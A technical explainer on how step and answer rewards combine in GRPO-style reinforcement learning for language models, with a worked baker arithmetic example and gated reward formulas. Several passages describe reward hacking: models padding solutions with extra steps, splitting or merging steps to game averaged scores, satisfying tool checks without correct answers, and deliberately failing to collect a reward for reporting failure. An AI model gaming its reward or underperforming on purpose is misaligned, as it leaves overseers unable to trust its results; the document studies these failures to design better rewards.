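# Conditional rewards for intermediate reasoning steps in reinforcement learning for language models

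## How a reward reaches the steps of a solution

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly attempts problems, a separate procedure scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. On mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results, the score often depends only on the final answer. Developers can also score the intermediate steps, but then they have to decide how to combine the two scores. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a correct step adds the same amount to the reward whether or not the final answer is right. In a conditional reward, the amount one component adds depends on the value of another. For example, a correct step might add to the reward only when the final answer is also correct.

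Whether such a condition changes what the model learns depends on how the training method uses the score to update the parameters. A widely used family of methods reduces each attempt to one number and applies it to every word of the attempt, which makes it hard to reward particular steps.

### One problem, eight attempts

A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left? The solution has a checkable intermediate result, 6 × 8 = 48, and a final answer, 48 − 20 = 28. A language model writes its solution token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and picks each token partly at random, so repeated attempts differ. One sampled attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem that training compares with each other form a group. Suppose that a group of eight comes out like this:

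- One clean solution finds 48 and answers 28.
- Three late slips find 48, subtract badly and answer 38.
- One lucky answer takes 6 × 8 to be 46, misreads the 20 as 18, and lands on 28.
- Three early errors take 6 × 8 to be 54 and answer 34.

The outcome reward, y, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is 1 for the clean solution and the lucky answer and 0 for the other six rollouts. The step reward, s, is given for an intermediate step judged correct or useful; here it is 1 for the four rollouts that reach 48. These judgments come from a checker, which may be a rule, a reference solution, a trained model or a prompted language model. Rules can check a lot. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compared final answers with known ones and ran programs against test cases. They added a second reward, with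 equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Their total is therefore a plain weighted sum, with no reward for a correct step.

Most reasoning does not offer a number to compare at every step, so the usual substitute is a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on about 800,000 human labels, each marking a step positive, negative or neutral. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. When the model chose among many sampled solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 78.2% of its choices were correct. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, which learns only whether solutions end correctly, and a smaller comparison on identical solutions gave a similar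 result. The study did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, so it shows that step labels help a reward model choose among finished solutions, but not that they help train a better solver.

Human labels are also expensive. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which tokens, steps or actions were responsible for an outcome, and includes process reward models among the solutions. The survey describes a cheaper labelling method, Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. The label reflects how likely a step is to lead to the right answer more than whether the step itself is correct. If the model habitually misread 20 as 18, for example, the false 46 would earn a good label. Guo and colleagues used no trained reward models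 for their reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps, because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better.

### From score to update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, measures each rollout against the others in its group. For G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, group mean μ and group standard deviation σ, the advantage of rollout i is

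A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

With the outcome reward, the baker's group has two ones and six zeros. So μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, and each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 against −0.58 for each wrong one. The optimiser then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping and a penalty for drifting from a reference model restrain the change. The updated model samples fresh groups, and the cycle repeats. Some variants skip the division by σ, which alters how much easy and hard problems count but not the sign of any advantage. (Zhang gives this shorter formula as GRPO itself, and credits the method to DeepSeek-R1 although *DeepSeekMath* came first.)

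The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which is trained to predict from each point in the text how much reward is still to come. PPO computes advantages from the gap between prediction and result, so two tokens in the same rollout can receive different credit even if the only reward arrives at the end. This requires training an extra network that is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that a value function is difficult to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

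### One number for every token

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The three rollouts with late slips therefore lower the probability of the correct step "6 × 8 = 48" as well as that of the bad subtraction. The lucky answer raises the probability of "6 × 8 = 46" just as the clean solution raises that of "6 × 8 = 48". *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that this gets worse when correct rollouts are rare. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong rollouts to right ones. If the lucky answer were the only correct one among the eight, its advantage would be √7, about 2.65, and no step in the group would be reinforced more strongly than the false "6 × 8 = 46".

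*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when several rollouts in a group begin with identical tokens, their combined training signal on those tokens is the same as if each rollout had received the average reward of all the rollouts that share the opening. An opening that tends to lead to right answers therefore receives positive credit even though nobody has scored the opening itself. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

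In the baker's group, four rollouts contain the correct 48, and one of those ends correctly. If all four word the step identically, their average reward is 0.25, the same as for the whole group. The +1.73 from the clean solution then cancels the three contributions of −0.58 from the late slips, so the correct step gets no net reward, while the false 46, which occurs once, still gets +1.73. Over many groups the correct step should get more reward than the false one, since 28 is easier to reach from 48 than from 46, but eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of that. Sullivan and Koller trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters and found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six. However, a few common first words count as a shared opening, and two rollouts that make the same step in different words don't count as sharing it. Methods that sample a single rollout per problem have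 no such cancellation, as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes, so useful steps in a failed attempt take the full penalty.

A model can still learn a lot from a single reward for each attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained with rewards only for answers and format, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhang argues that one score per attempt works reasonably well for a single written solution but becomes uninformative for agents that take dozens of turns, where one early wrong tool call causes every correct action after it to receive the same penalty. Since outcome rewards do teach mathematical reasoning, the case for step rewards in mathematics has to rest on how slowly or unsoundly outcome rewards teach it, and on the groups of attempts where they provide no learning signal.

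### When a group gives no signal

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each R_i equals μ and every advantage is zero. (σ is zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. The rollouts are independent draws, so all G of them are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, and the probabilities add:

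P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 rollouts per group and a success probability of p = 0.5, the answers are all right or all wrong in 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%, of groups, which then give no signal. At p = 0.02, the share is about 0.98⁸, or 85%, almost always because every answer is wrong. Larger groups reduce this share slowly. At the same p, it is 72% with the 16 rollouts Guo and colleagues used, and 27% with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

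Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, so the average success rate across a set is a poor guide to how many groups will give no signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and calculated that 44% of groups would give no signal at G = 8. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, measured the share in actual training runs where GRPO drew mathematics problems uniformly. With groups of eight, it was 54.2% for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 46.6% for one of 4 billion. At the worst point of a run in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no signal.

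A group of attempts gives no training signal from the final-answer reward when all of them are right, just as when all of them are wrong, and all-right groups become more common as the model improves. In one run in *Composition-RL* (2026), the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over half within 50 training steps and settled around 75%. A step reward can still provide a useful signal in both kinds of group. When all the attempts are wrong, it can distinguish late slips from early errors, provided the reward does not itself require a right answer. When all are right, it can distinguish clean solutions from those that reached the answer by luck.

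A group of rollouts can also have mixed rewards and still provide nothing useful to learn from. Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on a problem equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the average gradient of the rollouts marked correct and that of the rollouts marked wrong. σ is largest when the group divides evenly, but it is also above zero when the rewards differ only because of checker errors. According to the calculation in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), if a checker errs independently on 5% of rollouts, 34% of groups of eight entirely correct rollouts will appear mixed. If the checker wrongly fails one of the eight, that rollout receives an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35, so the largest correction in the group penalizes a correct solution.

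### How much a rollout earns, and which tokens get the credit

The phrase "rewarding a step" conflates two decisions. The reward rule sets how much reward a rollout receives given the checker's findings, and credit placement determines which tokens that reward affects. Zhang proposes that researchers state where credit enters training, whether through the reward, the advantage, a mask, the training target or the loss weight, and test that choice while keeping the model, data and sampling budget the same. This is sensible because methods that look alike in summary can differ in where credit enters.

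The step-scored version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* changes both the reward and its placement. A process reward model scores every step, the method normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outcome reward and changes only the placement. A teacher model locates the first mistake in each wrong rollout. Tokens from the mistake onwards keep their negative advantage, and tokens before it get an advantage of zero. The method then subtracts a constant from every token's advantage so that the group average is zero.

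The table shows these calculations for the baker's group, assuming that a step earns 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is wrong or builds on a mistake, and that the two steps are equally long. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the advantage of the multiplication tokens and the second is the advantage of the subtraction tokens.

| Rollout (number in group) | Outcome reward, same credit everywhere | Step scores, summed over later steps | Outcome reward, blame from the first mistake |
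|---|---|---|---|
| Clean solution (1) | +1.73 | +2.97 / +1.48 | +1.62 / +1.62 |
| Late slip (3) | −0.58 | +0.81 / −0.67 | −0.11 / −0.69 |
| Lucky answer (1) | +1.73 | −1.35 / −0.67 | +1.62 / +1.62 |
| Early error (3) | −0.58 | −1.35 / −0.67 | −0.69 / −0.69 |

Shifting the penalty within failed rollouts removes nearly all of it from the correct multiplication in those that slip late. It doesn't affect rollouts that reach the right answer by luck, because every step in them still gets full credit. Scoring each step corrects both problems if the checker is reliable.

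In *DeepSeekMath*'s test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step-scored GRPO did better than the outcome-only version. The two versions differed in both the scores and their placement, so the test can't show which caused the gain. Han and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, with a control in which the same teacher judged each rollout right or wrong and every token received equal credit. Their method beat both this control and ordinary GRPO in every setting they tried. Their student models, Phi-4-mini and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, were also small.

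Other systems also shift credit without changing the reward. *TreeAdv* (2026) arranges a group's rollouts as a tree of shared openings and gives each token the average advantage of the rollouts that pass through it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines a conditional reward rule with a change in credit placement. The reward rule deducts reward for excessive length only from successful rollouts. To change the placement of credit, it masks flagged tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and penalises them more heavily in rollouts with a negative one.

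A conditional reward changes the reward each rollout receives, but may not change how credit is placed within the rollout. Suppose that reaching 48 brings a bonus of 0.5, given only if the final answer is right. The clean solution now receives 1.5, the lucky answer 1 and the other six nothing, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +2.14, +1.24 and −0.56. The clean solution now ranks above the lucky one, which the outcome reward could not achieve. But each advantage still applies to a whole rollout, so the late slips' correct multiplication is penalised almost as heavily as before, and the false 46 still gains probability. Fixing either problem would require a rule that gives the late slips some reward or the lucky answer none, or a different placement of credit within the rollout.

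## Writing a reward that depends on an intermediate step

The bonus of 0.5 for reaching 48, open only to rollouts with the right answer, fits on one line: r = y + 0.5·s·y. Because s and y are each 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are, so it acts as a logical "and". With a term for the step alone, the formula becomes a general reward for one step check and one answer check:

r = a·s + b·y + c·s·y

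A correct step has weight a and a correct answer has weight b. A rollout that has both also gets a third weight, c, which can be negative.

This form covers every rule for two yes-or-no checks. The checks have four possible results, so a rule assigns four numbers, and three weights plus a constant can reproduce any four numbers. The constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. For example, *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) scores a right final answer +2 and a wrong one −1.5, before applying an overall multiplier. This is equivalent to b = 3.5 with a constant of −1.5.

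| Step s | Answer y | General reward | Weighted sum (c = 0) | Answer-gated step reward (a = 0) | Step-gated answer reward (b = 0) | Both required (a = b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a + b + c | a + b | b + c | a + c | c |
| 0 | 1 | b | b | b | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | a | a | 0 | a | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct step adds a to the reward when the answer is wrong and a + c when the answer is correct. Unless c = 0, these amounts differ, and no choice of a and b alone can reproduce the rule in all four cases. If a = 0, a correct step adds nothing unless the answer is also correct. If b = 0, a correct answer adds nothing unless the step is also correct, so the lucky baker who took 6 × 8 to be 46 earns no reward for reaching 28.

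Most of these columns have published examples. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares three weighted sums on a half-billion-parameter model, with a and b at 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses an answer-gated step reward with b = 0.25 and c = 0.75. Leaving aside small terms for format and consistency, a right answer with no confirmed steps gets a quarter of the reward it would get with every step confirmed. The core reward in *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies scores for the decision whether to reason at length, the reasoning and the answer, so a lucky guess that skips necessary reasoning gets nothing from the product. A product gates in both directions because the step score and the answer score each scale the other, as *H-GRPO* (2026) notes of its own reward.

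### The same rollouts under different rules

Suppose four rollouts on the baker's problem include one of each type: a clean solution (s = 1, y = 1), a lucky answer (0, 1), a late slip (1, 0) and an early error (0, 0). Under the answer-gated rule y + s·y, their rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so the clean solution has an advantage of 1.25 / 0.83, or 1.51. The same calculation gives the following results for the other rules.

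| Rule | Clean solution | Lucky answer | Late slip | Early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y (answer only) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| s + y | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| y + s·y | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| s + s·y | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| s·y | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

When the step and answer rewards are added, the lucky answer and the late slip both score exactly the group mean, so neither contributes to the update. If the step is rewarded only when the answer is correct, the lucky answer scores above the mean, while the late slip drops to the level of the early error despite its correct multiplication. If the answer is instead rewarded only when the step is correct, the late slip scores above the mean and the lucky answer drops to the level of the early error.

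The bare product s·y lowers the probability of everything except the clean solution. It is also the harshest rule when the checker errs, because a right solution loses its entire reward if the checker wrongly rejects one step. A graded step score is less harsh. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to search images, multiplies answer correctness by a process score between 0 and 1, so a right answer reached by a poor search can still earn a small reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) likewise gives zero for a wrong answer and the process score for a right one, on the grounds that any process reward for failed rollouts could encourage short or fluent wrong answers.

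If all four rollouts end with wrong answers and only one reaches 48, the sum s + y gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are then +1.73 for the rollout that reaches 48 and −0.58 for each of the others. Both y + s·y and s·y give four zeros and therefore no signal. With y = 0, the general formula reduces to a·s, so the group provides a signal only if a is nonzero.

A soft gate keeps a above zero without giving failed attempts full credit. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, multiply their step rewards by

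g(y) = η + (1 − η)·y

with η = 0.25, so that a correct step counts in full when the answer is right and for a quarter when it is wrong. If the full weight of the step is w, this is the general formula with a = η·w and c = (1 − η)·w. Setting η to 1 recovers the weighted sum, and setting it to 0 recovers the hard gate. *SpatialCORE* (2026) applies the same kind of gate to a reward for locating objects in an image.

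With w = b = 1 and η = 0.25, the advantages in the mixed group of four are +1.53, +0.24, −0.72 and −1.04. The late slip (−0.72) now ranks above the early error (−1.04) but is still well below the mean. In the all-wrong group, the late slip gets +1.73, exactly as under the full sum, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels a factor of 0.25, or even one of 0.01. Only a variant of GRPO that skips this division preserves the discount in the all-wrong group.

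The step gate can also be soft. *Evidence-RL* (2026) multiplies the answer reward by ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2)), where m measures how strongly the relevant region of an image supports the response, and then adds 0.1·m to break ties. A correct answer receives a reward of about 0.90 at m = 0.2 and 0.10 at m = −0.2.

The weight c can also be negative. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1 if the model's notes on the retrieved documents contain the true answer. In the general formula, this is a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = −0.1. The clean and lucky solutions earn the same reward because the notes don't affect the reward for a correct answer.

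### What a condition can depend on

In every rule so far, the step reward has depended on the final answer of the same rollout and taken the form g(y)·s. Designers have also made it depend on earlier steps, the whole group's results, or training progress.

When a step makes sense only after others, a check on the step alone can give credit for work done out of order. *StructRL* (2026) has the example of a robot packing lunch. It must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box, and closing counts as progress only after both additions. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, write such a condition as a product. Let h_j be 1 if step j passes its own check, and let P(i) be the set of all steps on which step i depends, directly or indirectly. The credit for step i is then

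z_i = h_i × ∏ h_j, for all j in P(i)

If any prerequisite fails, z_i is zero. In their system, the final answer is the last step and depends on all the others, so its reward is a step-gated answer reward with many required steps. Simpler versions have a single prerequisite. For example, *MATCH* (2026), which trains models to call software tools, checks a call's arguments only if the model has named the right tool.

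A condition on the group lets the same rollout earn different rewards depending on how the others turned out. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use the scores of a process reward model only when every rollout in the group has a wrong answer. For a single step check, the idea comes to

r_i = y_i + s_i × ∏ (1 − y_k), for all rollouts k in the group

The product is 1 in an all-wrong group and 0 as soon as one rollout succeeds, so training on mixed groups is ordinary GRPO and still reinforces the false 46. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no right answer on 45.6% of problems in the MATH set, and after a pass of GRPO the figure was still 39.9%. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) does nearly the opposite, giving correct solutions a process reward whose size ranges from zero in an all-wrong group to the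 maximum in an all-right one. Agrawal and colleagues use a step checker to supply a signal on problems the model cannot yet solve, whereas the other method uses one to refine the reasoning on problems the model already solves.

Training progress can also decide when step rewards apply. Xie and colleagues trained models to state intermediate answers as they go, and give a bonus for correct ones only if the final answer is right, the format is valid, and accuracy on the current training batch has not fallen much since the previous batch. Leaving out the format check, the bonus at batch t is proportional to

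s·y·1[Acc(t) > Acc(t − 1) − ε]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.05. That margin is narrow for their batches of 16 problems with eight attempts at each. If accuracy is near one half and not changing, chance alone should push it down by more than 0.05, and so switch off the bonus, in at least a fifth of batches. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) relies on a schedule instead, which gradually moves weight from auxiliary step rewards to answer accuracy. A schedule is immune to that noise, but it also takes no account of whether the model is in fact improving.

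### From one step to many

The obvious extension to K steps adds a bonus for each correct one:

r = a·(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) + b·y

The answer contributes at most b, but the total for steps grows with the length of the solution. A wrong rollout therefore outscores a right one once it has more than b/a additional correct steps. Suppose b = 1 and a = 0.25, and three rollouts pad the baker's problem out to six true statements (there are 6 trays, each tray holds 8 rolls, and so on) before wrongly answering 38. A fourth writes only 6 × 8 = 48 and correctly answers 28. The three wrong rollouts earn 1.5 each and the correct one earns 1.25, which gives the only right answer in the group an advantage of −1.73. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that a correct rollout can receive a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the sum.

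Models can learn to exploit step rewards. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that summing step rewards made a model more likely to write "thinking" steps and less likely to write incorrect solution steps, until it became what the paper calls an armchair general. Giving step rewards only when the final answer is correct removes the incentive to pad wrong answers with extra steps. But padding can still increase the reward for correct answers, so the total step reward also needs a limit.

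The usual limit is to average over the steps, but *ScalePRM* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many small steps, which raised the fraction correct. Under another scheme that divided by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored one out of one. Li and colleagues prevent padding with extra steps by matching each step against a reference solution and counting each reference step only once, so that unmatched steps lower the average. Their formula still divides by the number of steps the model wrote, so a solution that shows one matching step would score 1.0, while a fuller one with four matches out of five would score 0.8.

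Dividing by the number of required steps avoids both problems but requires a list of those steps. Xie and colleagues have such lists and fix the total reward for intermediate answers at 0.5, however many there are. They tried three ways of splitting it. If a problem has three intermediate answers and the model gets the first two, an all-or-none rule gives nothing, equal shares give 0.33, and a rule that favours early steps gives 0.25. The last rule would give only 0.14 for the second and third answers without the first. *SmartSearch* (2026), which counts good and bad search queries, instead sets lower and upper bounds on what the counts can contribute.

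In long tasks, the reward can also count the same step repeatedly. If an agent is rewarded for its total progress after every action, a subgoal that it completes at action 3 of 10 and keeps intact counts eight times. Chen and colleagues' *ViStep-RL* rewards the change in progress instead, so the subgoal counts once, and losing and regaining it adds nothing.

A designer can also give the answer a large weight relative to the steps. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer 5 points, the same as all the tool-call checks combined. With lower answer weights, the model satisfied the checks without producing correct answers. Liu and Xie combine their weights with the gate, so a wrong answer can score at most 1.45 and a right one in valid format scores at least 1.60. Without the gate, a wrong answer could score up to 2.80 under the same weights.

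### Choices to record

A reader who wants to reproduce a conditional reward, or to find out whether the condition mattered, needs to know its exact condition, thresholds, weights and placement. Small differences in any of them change what the model learns.

The condition should appear as a formula, because a description in words can be stricter or looser than the code. Xie and colleagues describe their progress condition as improvement over the previous batch, but under their formula the bonus still applies even if accuracy falls by almost 0.05.

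Thresholds convert graded scores into the binary values s and y. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* counts an intermediate calculation as correct if it is within 0.00001 of the expected value. Shi and colleagues score answers by word overlap and give the 0.1 for good retrieval only when the overlap is exactly zero. A 20-word response that includes the one-word correct answer therefore scores 2/21, or about 0.095, which is less than the 0.1 that a response with no overlap would earn after the same retrieval.

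The weight of each intermediate answer depends on the divisor. For equal shares, Xie and colleagues' formula divides a weight of 0.5 by the number of intermediate answers, but their pseudocode divides it by the number of all answers, including the final one. On a problem with two intermediate answers, each is worth 0.25 under the formula and 0.17 under the pseudocode.

*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) attaches each step reward to the tokens that produced the action and compares it only with rewards for the same type of action. Liu and Xie also normalise the reward for each part of a solution separately, and note that their guarantee that right answers outrank wrong ones applies to total rewards, not to the advantages of individual tokens. In the mixed group of four with η = 0.25, if every token takes the advantage of its whole rollout, the lucky answer's false 46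 gets an advantage of +0.24 and the late slip's correct 48 gets −0.72. If the multiplication tokens instead take only the gated step reward, normalised across the group, the false 46 gets −0.76 and the correct 48 gets −0.15.

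## When a weighted sum is enough and when it is not

Before adding a gate, a designer can write down what each of the four possible results is worth. Suppose that on the baker's problem a clean solution is worth 1, a lucky answer 0.3, a late slip 0.2 and an early error 0. A weighted sum would have to value the clean solution at 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. The missing 0.5 is the weight that the condition has to carry. If v₁₁ is the value of passing both checks, v₁₀ of passing only the step check, v₀₁ of passing only the answer check and v₀₀ of passing neither, then

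c = v₁₁ − v₁₀ − v₀₁ + v₀₀

If c comes out at zero, a weighted sum states the goal exactly.

A nonzero c alone does not justify a gate, because two different rewards can have the same best policy. A policy is the model's rule for choosing what to write next, and the best policy earns the highest average reward. So the designer also needs to know which results the model can reach on each prompt and how often s and y disagree in a sample of its rollouts.

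### When the gate changes nothing

If the model can pass both checks on every prompt, the best policy under any weighted sum with positive weights is to pass both every time. The reward a·s + b·y cannot exceed a + b, and only a rollout that passes both checks reaches that maximum. If c·s·y is added, this policy is still the best one as long as passing both checks earns strictly more than passing either one alone, which holds when c is greater than both −a and −b. Shi and colleagues' search reward has a = 0.1 and c = −0.1, so passing both checks earns exactly as much as passing only the y check.

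The premise that the model can pass both checks fails more often than one might expect. A checker may reject a valid method, or a length limit may leave no room for the required step. The model must then fail one check to pass the other, and the weights determine which. The weights also matter when the model can pass both checks if training penalizes drift from the reference model, because the optimal policy then still produces some rollouts of every kind, in proportions that depend on the differences between their rewards.

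A gate is also redundant if a correct answer implies a correct step. For example, a proof assistant accepts a complete formal proof only if every step is valid. Then s·y equals y on every rollout, and the general reward reduces to a·s + (b + c)·y. The gate only raises the answer's weight from b to b + c, and if a = 0, GRPO cancels that increase when it divides by the standard deviation.

In ordinary written reasoning, a right answer usually, but not always, means that the steps are right. The share of right answers that contain a wrong step should therefore be measured and compared with the checker's own error rate. Suppose that 2% of right answers contain a wrong step and the checker catches all of them, but it also rejects 5% of sound solutions. The gate then withholds the bonus from 2% of right answers correctly and from 4.9% by mistake, so about 71% of the right answers that lose the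 bonus should have kept it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a graded answer to the same question. For a model that reasons before giving a verdict, it proves a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct. The bound is strong when the pattern of correct steps largely determines the outcome and the model's verdicts are mostly right. When that pattern only weakly determines the outcome, or the model still gets many verdicts wrong, the bound weakens and the outcome reward need not carry information about steps.

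### Goals that no weights can express

The average reward of a policy under the general formula is

a·P(s = 1) + b·P(y = 1) + c·P(s = 1 and y = 1)

With c = 0, the expected reward depends only on the step accuracy and the answer accuracy, not on whether correct steps and correct answers occur in the same rollouts. For example, on a given prompt, a policy that gets both the step and the answer right half the time and both wrong the other half has the same expected reward as a policy that always gets exactly one of them right, each half the time.

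| | Both right | Step only | Answer only | Neither | Average weighted sum | Average with c·s·y added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | (a + b)/2 | (a + b + c)/2 |
| Policy B | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |

Every weighted sum gives A and B the same score, and adding any positive c puts A ahead. If A's success rate falls to 49%, a weighted sum with a = b = 1 scores B higher, by 1.00 to 0.98, although B never produces a sound solution. Raising c to just over 0.04 puts A ahead again.

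A pair of rewards in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows the same tie. The model must write a path through a graph to a target. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole path is valid and 0 otherwise. The process reward adds 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each move along an edge that does not exist. A path that reaches the target with one illegal move therefore scores 0, as does a legal path that never reaches it. Suppose one policy writes a valid path half the time and otherwise makes one illegal move and misses the target, while a second policy alternates between the two zero-scoring paths. Both average 0 under the process reward, but under the outcome reward the first averages 0.5 and the second 0. Where a valid path exists, both rewards have the same best policy, so the difference is in how they rank imperfect policies.

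The largest such differences can be gets smaller as the model improves. If the step and the answer are each right 50% of the time, both can be right in anywhere from 0% to 50% of rollouts. If each is right 90% of the time, the range is only 80% to 90%. A designer who cares about sound solutions can therefore gain the most from the product term when accuracies are moderate.

For some goals, no weighted sum ranks even single rollouts correctly. Suppose a model should report failure exactly when its derivation has failed. Let d be 1 if the derivation holds and q be 1 if the model reports success, with each being 0 otherwise. The designer wants the matching cases of (d, q), which are (1,1) and (0,0), to earn more than the mixed ones. With a sum a·d + b·q, ranking (1,1) above (1,0) requires a positive b, while ranking (0,0) above (0,1) requires a negative b. Adding a constant doesn't help, because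 it shifts all four rewards equally. The reward 1 − d − q + 2·d·q gives 1 to each matching case and 0 to each mixed one.

This reward is also flawed, because a model could earn all of it by failing every problem and reporting each failure. Suppose an honestly reported failure earns v instead of 1, and the model solves a problem with probability p but can't tell whether it has succeeded. Attempting the problem and reporting success earns p on average, while making a deliberate error and reporting failure earns v. The model therefore does better by failing on purpose whenever p is below v, which means below 50% at v = 0.5 and below 10% at v = 0.1.

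The impossibility is specific to the pair of checks used. If the designer replaces q with a check m that equals 1 when the report matches the derivation, the plain sum 0.5·d + m gives 1.5 and 1 to the honest cases and 0.5 and 0 to the others. The condition is now in the checker rather than the formula, so anyone comparing "a weighted sum" with "a gate" should examine the checker too.

### Weights that hold only at a certain rate of exchange

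More often, suitable weights exist but work only while the model's options stay as they are. Suppose one policy gets 60% of steps and 50% of answers right, and another gets 90% of steps and 40% of answers. With equal weights of 1, the sum prefers the second, by 1.30 to 1.10. With a = 0.2 and b = 1 it prefers the first, by 0.62 to 0.58. In general, a sum favours chasing steps when

a × (gain in step accuracy) > b × (loss in answer accuracy)

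Here the gain in step accuracy is 0.3 and the loss in answer accuracy is 0.1, so the ranking flips when a exceeds a third of b. The designer chooses a and b, but the trade-off between step and answer accuracy depends on what the model learns during training. If it later learns to gain the same 30 points of step accuracy while losing only one point of answer accuracy, the threshold drops to a thirtieth of b, and a = 0.2 no longer prevents the flip. A sweep over weights, like the one in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tests only the trade-offs that arose for one model on one set of problems.

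A gate limits this trade but does not eliminate it. Under y + s·y, a policy's average reward is between one and two times its answer accuracy. The policy with 50% of answers right therefore averages at least 0.5, and no policy with less than 25% right can overtake it, even with perfect steps. With the smaller bonus of y + 0.5·s·y, this threshold rises to a third. Under the ungated sum s + y, a policy with perfect steps and only 11% of answers right would beat the policy with 50% right.

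Examples from older reinforcement learning show how an agent can trade the main goal for intermediate rewards. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle-riding agent that earns extra reward for balancing and may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the destination risks a fall. They also describe a robot footballer whose accumulated reward for touching the ball outweighs its reward for scoring goals. According to the slides, careful scaling of the rewards might fix the bicycle problem but is tricky in practice. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which attempts earn the most total reward.

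Repetition also affects length. *ProRL* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, analyses a simplified policy that only decides whether to continue or stop. If the expected reward of each further step always exceeds some positive minimum, gradient training pushes the expected length to its maximum. *PRPO* (2026) reports that training on process rewards alone (b = 0) tends to collapse. It notes that scoring a solution by its worst step avoids the collapse but discards the information in the higher scores. For pass-or-fail steps, the minimum equals the product, so scoring by the worst step is also a gate.

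### Stating a goal and learning it

A gate may be necessary to state a goal but not help a model learn it. Policy B never passes both checks in one rollout, so all its rollouts score 0 under s·y and its groups give no signal. The equal-weight sum s + y is no better, because it gives every rollout 1. The product ranks A above B, but it gives no signal for training B toward A until the model happens to produce a clean solution.

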